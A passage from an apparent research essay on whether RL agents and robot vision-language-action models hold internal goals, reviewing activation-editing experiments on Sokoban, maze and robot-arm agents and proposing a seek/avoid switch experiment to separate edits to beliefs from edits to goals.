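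On a nearly empty level, the 2024 team used edits to steer a box along a roundabout path for four steps. When they stopped editing, the agent worked out a shorter path to the target and took it. But when two routes were equally good, an edit could commit the agent to either one. The agent also tended to resist edits that would push a box somewhere it could never get out of. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that this may be partly a malfunction, since they changed only one square and left contradictory information on the others. Still, the edits seem to have changed a plan that the network keeps rebuilding from the boxes and targets it sees.

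The path channels don't appear to penalise length, so the edits may not be overriding a preference for short routes. Paths grow a few squares at a time, and the agent usually takes a short one because it connects a box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The training reward did penalise length, so the network's standard for plans differs slightly from the reward, though harmlessly in this case.

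*ManipScope* (2026), a robotics benchmark, offers a useful way to distinguish changes of action from changes of goal. It runs a robot-control model on one instruction, replaces some of the model's internal representations with those from a run on another instruction, and measures how much the commanded movement changes and whether it shifts towards the other instruction's target. Suppose the original command would bring the arm 2 cm from the first instruction's target and 30 cm from the other, and after the replacement the distances are 10 cm and 25 cm. The first distance minus the second has gone from −28 cm to −15 cm, a shift of 13 cm in favour of the other target, even though the arm is still heading for the original one.

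The replacements clearly changed the robot's actions, but the tests did not show that they usefully transferred the goal. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and note that it doesn't rule out some influence on the goal. By the same standard, a high success rate for editing single moves in Sokoban shows control over the agent's actions but does not show whether anything about its goal has changed.

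### Why Sokoban leaves little to retarget

*Searching for Goals* acknowledges that the Sokoban agents plan over long horizons, but says, without explaining why, that the environment makes retargeting infeasible. The likely reason is that the agent always has to cover the targets with boxes, even though the targets move from level to level, like the cheese. Sending a box to a different target also changes little, because a finished level has a box on all four.

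Both descriptions of the corridor agent also fit here, but the changing-goal description is unusually concrete for this network because the backward paths it plans start at the squares where its filters detect a target.

An experimenter would also have to intervene there to change the kind of goal. If the filters responded to some other kind of tile, the same machinery might plan routes to that tile instead, which would be close to what Wentworth had in mind. But apart from the targets, a Sokoban board has only walls, floor, boxes and the agent, so the experimenter would have to add a new kind of object, which the network has never learned to distinguish. "Infeasible" is too strong for moving the goal's location, though. Eight of the network's channels mainly mark where the targets are, so an experimenter could try marking an empty floor square in them. The edit would have to overcome the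 input from the real board, which feeds into every layer each time the network runs.

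## Experiments that can tell the two descriptions apart

Most of the experiments so far are compatible with both descriptions of the corridor agent:

| Case | What carried the target | What the experimenter changed | What the agent did | Which description survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | A tendency to go right, stored in the weights | The coin's position | Ran past the coin | A fixed goal of going right, or no goal at all |
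| Maze, cheese moved | The cheese and the top-right corner | The cheese's position | Went to the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others | Both, with an added rule for choosing |
| Maze, channel 55 edited | Channels that track the cheese | One activation | Often walked to the marked spot | Both: a false belief or a new destination |
| Maze with two objects | Colour and shape | Which objects were present | Chose by features that depended on its seed and training history | Both |
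| Partner with a route | The partner's movements | Whether the partner was right | Followed the wrong partner despite penalties | Imitation fits better than seeking the correct order |
| Craftax | The surroundings and inventory | Activations, then a few weights | Ignored the first edit, changed activity after the second | Both |
| Sokoban | Visible targets | Steps of an internal plan | Took another route to the same targets | Both, because the goal stayed the same |

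The experimenters always judged the agent's target by where it went or what it collected. They differed mainly in whether they changed the scene or edited a variable inside the network. Changing the scene shows which cue the agent uses, but both descriptions predict the same behaviour afterwards, so more tests of this kind won't tell them apart. Editing the network could separate them if the agent also used the edited variable for something other than reaching its target, but none of these experiments tested for a second use.

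Several confounds also make the results harder to interpret, though each has a control.

### The scene changes along with the goal

Moving the cheese also changes the distances that influence whether network 5 pursues it. With an agent that takes instructions, an experimenter can move the object without changing the request and, in a separate test, change the request without changing the scene.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, ran both tests on six vision-language-action models, which control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They recorded where the gripper first closed. Three explanations predict different results:

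| What guides the arm | Object moved, same request | Same scene, new request |
|---|---|---|
| A habit tied to the scene | Place where the original task led | Place where the original task led |
| A habit tied to the instruction | Requested object's place in training | Requested object's place in training |
| The object seen by the cameras | Object's new place | Requested object's current place |

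When the object moved, five models closed the gripper almost exclusively at its old place. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. This test can't distinguish going where the scene's original task led from going where the requested object was during training, because both are the same place. When the request changed, three models still went where the original task had led. The new request changed the destination of π0.5 and its two relatives, but mostly to where the newly requested object had been during training.

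### An edit to perception passes for an edit to the goal

For the mouse that walks to a spot marked in channel 55, the best control is a second task that uses the same variable, such as the avoidance task in the corridor.

Another useful experiment tests whether perception and choice of destination are separate in the network. In π0.5, the instruction can affect the arm through the image, by picking out the named object, or directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn. On a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The model was therefore locating the moved object, but the direct route often sent the arm to the old place.

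They then used this result to correct the arm without further training. If *v* is the model's predicted update to its planned movement, they replaced it with

ṽ = v + a·v_g − v_d,

where v_g and v_d are the changes in *v* that result from blocking the image route and the direct route, and *a* sets how much to strengthen the image route. On a larger test with moved objects, the arm reached the target in 52.6% of episodes, up from 22.0%. Even so, one can still say either that the unmodified arm wants the old place or that it wants the object and acts on outdated information about where it is.

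One can also build a model with separate slots for beliefs and desires. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, with a model that predicts where simulated pedestrians will go. The model has no destination of its own, but an experimenter can edit each slot and compare the effects. Replacing a pedestrian's inferred desires with a desire for one type of activity raised the predicted probability of destinations of that type by about 0.34 on average. Marking the pedestrian's actual destination as closed in the belief slot lowered its predicted probability by only 0.015. The two numbers measure different things, but the second shows that a belief edit can have a small effect even when the experimenter knows which variable holds the belief.

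Doering and colleagues also compared the edited predictions with a simulated pedestrian who really had the edited beliefs or desires. A similar check could work for a mouse. After an edit to where it believes the cheese is, it should behave like a mouse in a room where the cheese is really there.

### A decoded goal may only restate the observation

Before claiming to have decoded an internal goal, an experimenter should train the same probe on the raw observation, as in *Searching for Goals*, and then test with an edit whether the agent uses what the probe finds.

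A goal is especially easy to decode when the input includes an instruction. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes a case where the instruction to π0.5 changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce. The new target could be decoded from the model's activations, but the model's attention stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot grasped it under both instructions.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested whether information decoded from the language model GPT-OSS-20B controls its actions as it moves through a text grid. Their probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal. They then copied in activations from a run with the agent or the goal in a different place, at one of three layers. None of the 456 edits changed the predicted move. Copying at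 all layers always changed it. Copying between runs that called for the same move left it unchanged in all 144 cases.

This last control shows that the copying didn't simply disrupt the model. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the relevant information is spread across layers. But copying at every layer is nearly the same as giving the model the other input, so we can learn little from its success about where the model represents its goal.

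### The cue affects whether the agent pursues the goal

With a mouse like network 5, the experimenter should measure separately whether the agent pursues the cue and where it goes when it does. One way is to use only scenes in which the unedited agent reliably pursues the cue at both the old and the new location, but this doesn't test the scenes left out. Training with the cue in many places is better, since it should leave fewer scenes to exclude.

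An object can also attract the agent without being its target. Arghal and colleagues put a key in grids without a door, where it had no use. The language model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. They also built grids with two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of those runs.

If nothing else favoured either route, a model unaffected by the key would take the key's route about half the time. But the model could take that route more often for other reasons, so its runs should be compared with runs on the same grid without the key. The researchers ran both versions. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, and its paths often differed between the two. A moved-cheese experiment could likewise compare each maze with a copy that has no cheese.

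### Targets near the trained region respond better

To allow for where the mouse would have gone anyway, Mini and colleagues divided each square's edited path score by its unedited score.

A path score can't exceed 1, so the unedited score limits how large the ratio can be. A square with an unedited score of 0.9 can reach a ratio of at most 1.11, while one that starts at 0.4 can reach 2.5. A larger ratio far from the mouse's usual route may just reflect more room for improvement. It is best to report both scores as well as the ratio, and to count how often the agent reaches the target.

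In two of Zhang and colleagues' five tasks, the moved object stood where a different task's object had been in training, so the arm could reach it by repeating a learned movement. As another control, they left out those cases, which lowered their count for π0.5 from 42 to 29.

Reflecting or rotating the whole scene would also help, because it moves the target without making the route harder or easier. Arghal and colleagues did this with their grids and found no significant change in performance. A mouse that favours the top-right corner would probably fail this test, which would reveal the habit before anyone tried an edit.

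### A room with cheese, water and a switch

A new experiment could combine these controls. Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a square room, with cheese in one corner and water in another. A switch indicates which object matters in that episode. When a light is off, the mouse earns a reward for going to that object. When the light is on, the mouse must avoid the object by going to the opposite corner.

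The two objects can be placed in 12 ways, and the switch and the light each have two settings, which makes 48 combinations. The trainer uses all of them equally often, so the agent doesn't learn to favor one corner. The kind of goal also varies, so comparing activations between switch settings could reveal a code for the kind of goal.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained mice on one object and then another, and found that some features influence preferences much more than others. The drawings of cheese and water should therefore differ about equally from the background. Half of the mice could train with the two drawings swapped, to check that the results don't depend on which drawing stands for which object.

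Now put the cheese at the top left and the water at the top right, and set the switch to cheese. The experimenter leaves the picture, switch and light alone and tries three activation edits:

- A belief edit overwrites the stored position of the cheese with "bottom left".
- A location-target edit overwrites the mouse's destination with "bottom left".
- A goal-kind edit overwrites the network's internal record of the switch with "water".

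| Edit | Where the mouse goes when seeking | Where it goes when avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| None | top left | bottom right |
| Belief | bottom left | top right |
| Location target | bottom left | bottom left |
| Goal kind | top right | bottom left |

The seeking and avoidance tests together identify the edit, because each edit produces a different pair of results. The seeking test alone can't separate the belief edit from the location-target edit, and the avoidance test alone can't separate the location-target edit from the goal-kind edit.

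As in the corridor, if the edited mouse goes to the top right when avoiding, that favours the fixed-goal description, at least for the edited variable. If it goes to the bottom left in both tests, its behaviour is closer to the changing-goal description.

A fourth kind of edit makes the network mistake the water and the cheese for each other. The mouse then goes to the top right when seeking and the bottom left when avoiding, just as it does with the goal-kind edit. The two edits give different results when the real switch is set to water and the light is off. A mouse with the goal-kind edit still goes to the water at the top right, while a mouse that has confused the two objects goes to the top left because it takes the cheese there for water.

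Before editing anything, the experimenter has to find the variables. Comparing normal runs should help:

- The cheese's stored position should change when the cheese moves, but not when the light or the switch changes.
- The record of the switch should change only with the switch.
- The destination should be the same when the mouse seeks cheese at the bottom left and when it avoids cheese at the top right.

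A group of activations may encode both the cheese's position and the light's setting. Copying the whole group from a seeking run into an avoiding run could then send the mouse to the corner where the cheese was in the seeking run, which would look like a location-target edit. The experimenter should therefore exclude activations that change when only the light changes.

The network may well hold a position in its early layers and a destination in its later ones. If so, edits at different layers would give different results, and the layer where the results change would be roughly where the network turns a position into a destination.

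### The closest experiments so far

No study published since 2025 appears to have used this design. The closest is *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which edits three parts of a vision-language-action model while keeping the images and instruction the same. Two objects lie at opposite ends of a table, and the instruction names one of them.

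The researchers describe an early edit to the object's name as changing what the robot looks for, a middle edit to the image as changing where it perceives each object, and a late edit as changing the position it aims for. These are close to the goal-kind, belief and location-target edits. They first replaced the activations at each place with those from a run that targeted the other object, and each replacement redirected the arm's predicted movement. They then reproduced most of the effect with far smaller edits:

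| Edit | Features edited, on average | Share of the full replacement's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Object's name | 2.15 | 83.8% |
| Image | 20.40 | 84.6% |
| Target position | 1.00 | 99.7% |

Here a feature is a group of three directions in the activations. The robot's only task was to reach for objects, and all three edits sent the arm towards the other object. The labels "what", "where" and "position" therefore depend on which part of the network the researchers edited. They are plausible, and an avoidance task would test them.

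The researchers tested only the edit to the object's name over whole episodes, with the robot receiving new images as it moved. In 60 trials, the robot always went for the substituted object and put it in the basket 93.3% of the time. They note that testing the other two edits this way would require following moving parts of the image and adapting to the robot's changing position.

In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) also redirected π0.5 by changing its internal features for one goal word. The edits worked up to layer 6 for an object's location but only up to layer 2 for its identity. When they also replaced activations for the camera images, the edits worked up to layer 13 for both. This suggests that information about the goal spreads from the word to the image in the early layers, so editing only the word at a later layer may miss it.

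A robot's path can change without its destination changing. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an edit meant to bring a robot closer to a yellow-and-white mug. After 2.4 seconds the arm was 24.1 cm from that mug instead of 26.9 cm, but it was still heading for a white mug. For the same reason, the outcome measured in the proposed design is the corner where the mouse ends up.

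*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) comes closest to the avoidance test, with prompts for robot models such as "Don't pick up X". These prompts don't say what to do instead, so a robot that does nothing would also comply. But the mouse has to go to a particular corner, which makes its mistakes informative.

### What the design leaves open

A network may still have the variable even if an edit has no effect. Editing one layer may leave copies in others, as may have happened in the language model that Arghal and colleagues studied. The network may also have learned the variable poorly. For example, Doering and colleagues' belief slot was much less accurate about which places a pedestrian believed were closed than about which ones the pedestrian believed were open.

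The design can sometimes reveal that the experimenter missed a copy of the cheese's position. Suppose the mouse keeps one record of the position for seeking and another for avoiding, and the experimenter edits only the first. The mouse then goes to the bottom left when seeking and to the bottom right when avoiding, which matches none of the rows in the table. The experimenter would know to look for a second copy, but not where to find it.

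The answer would apply to the mouse trained in this room, not to network 5, which never had to avoid cheese.

The switch raises the same ambiguity. A mouse that obeys it could have a goal that changes between cheese and water, or a fixed goal of reaching whatever the switch indicates. After the goal-kind edit, the mouse may want water or may have a false belief about the switch. Training it to report the switch's setting would again supply a second use, but the experimenter would have to decide whether the report expressed a belief about the switch or was another learned response to it.
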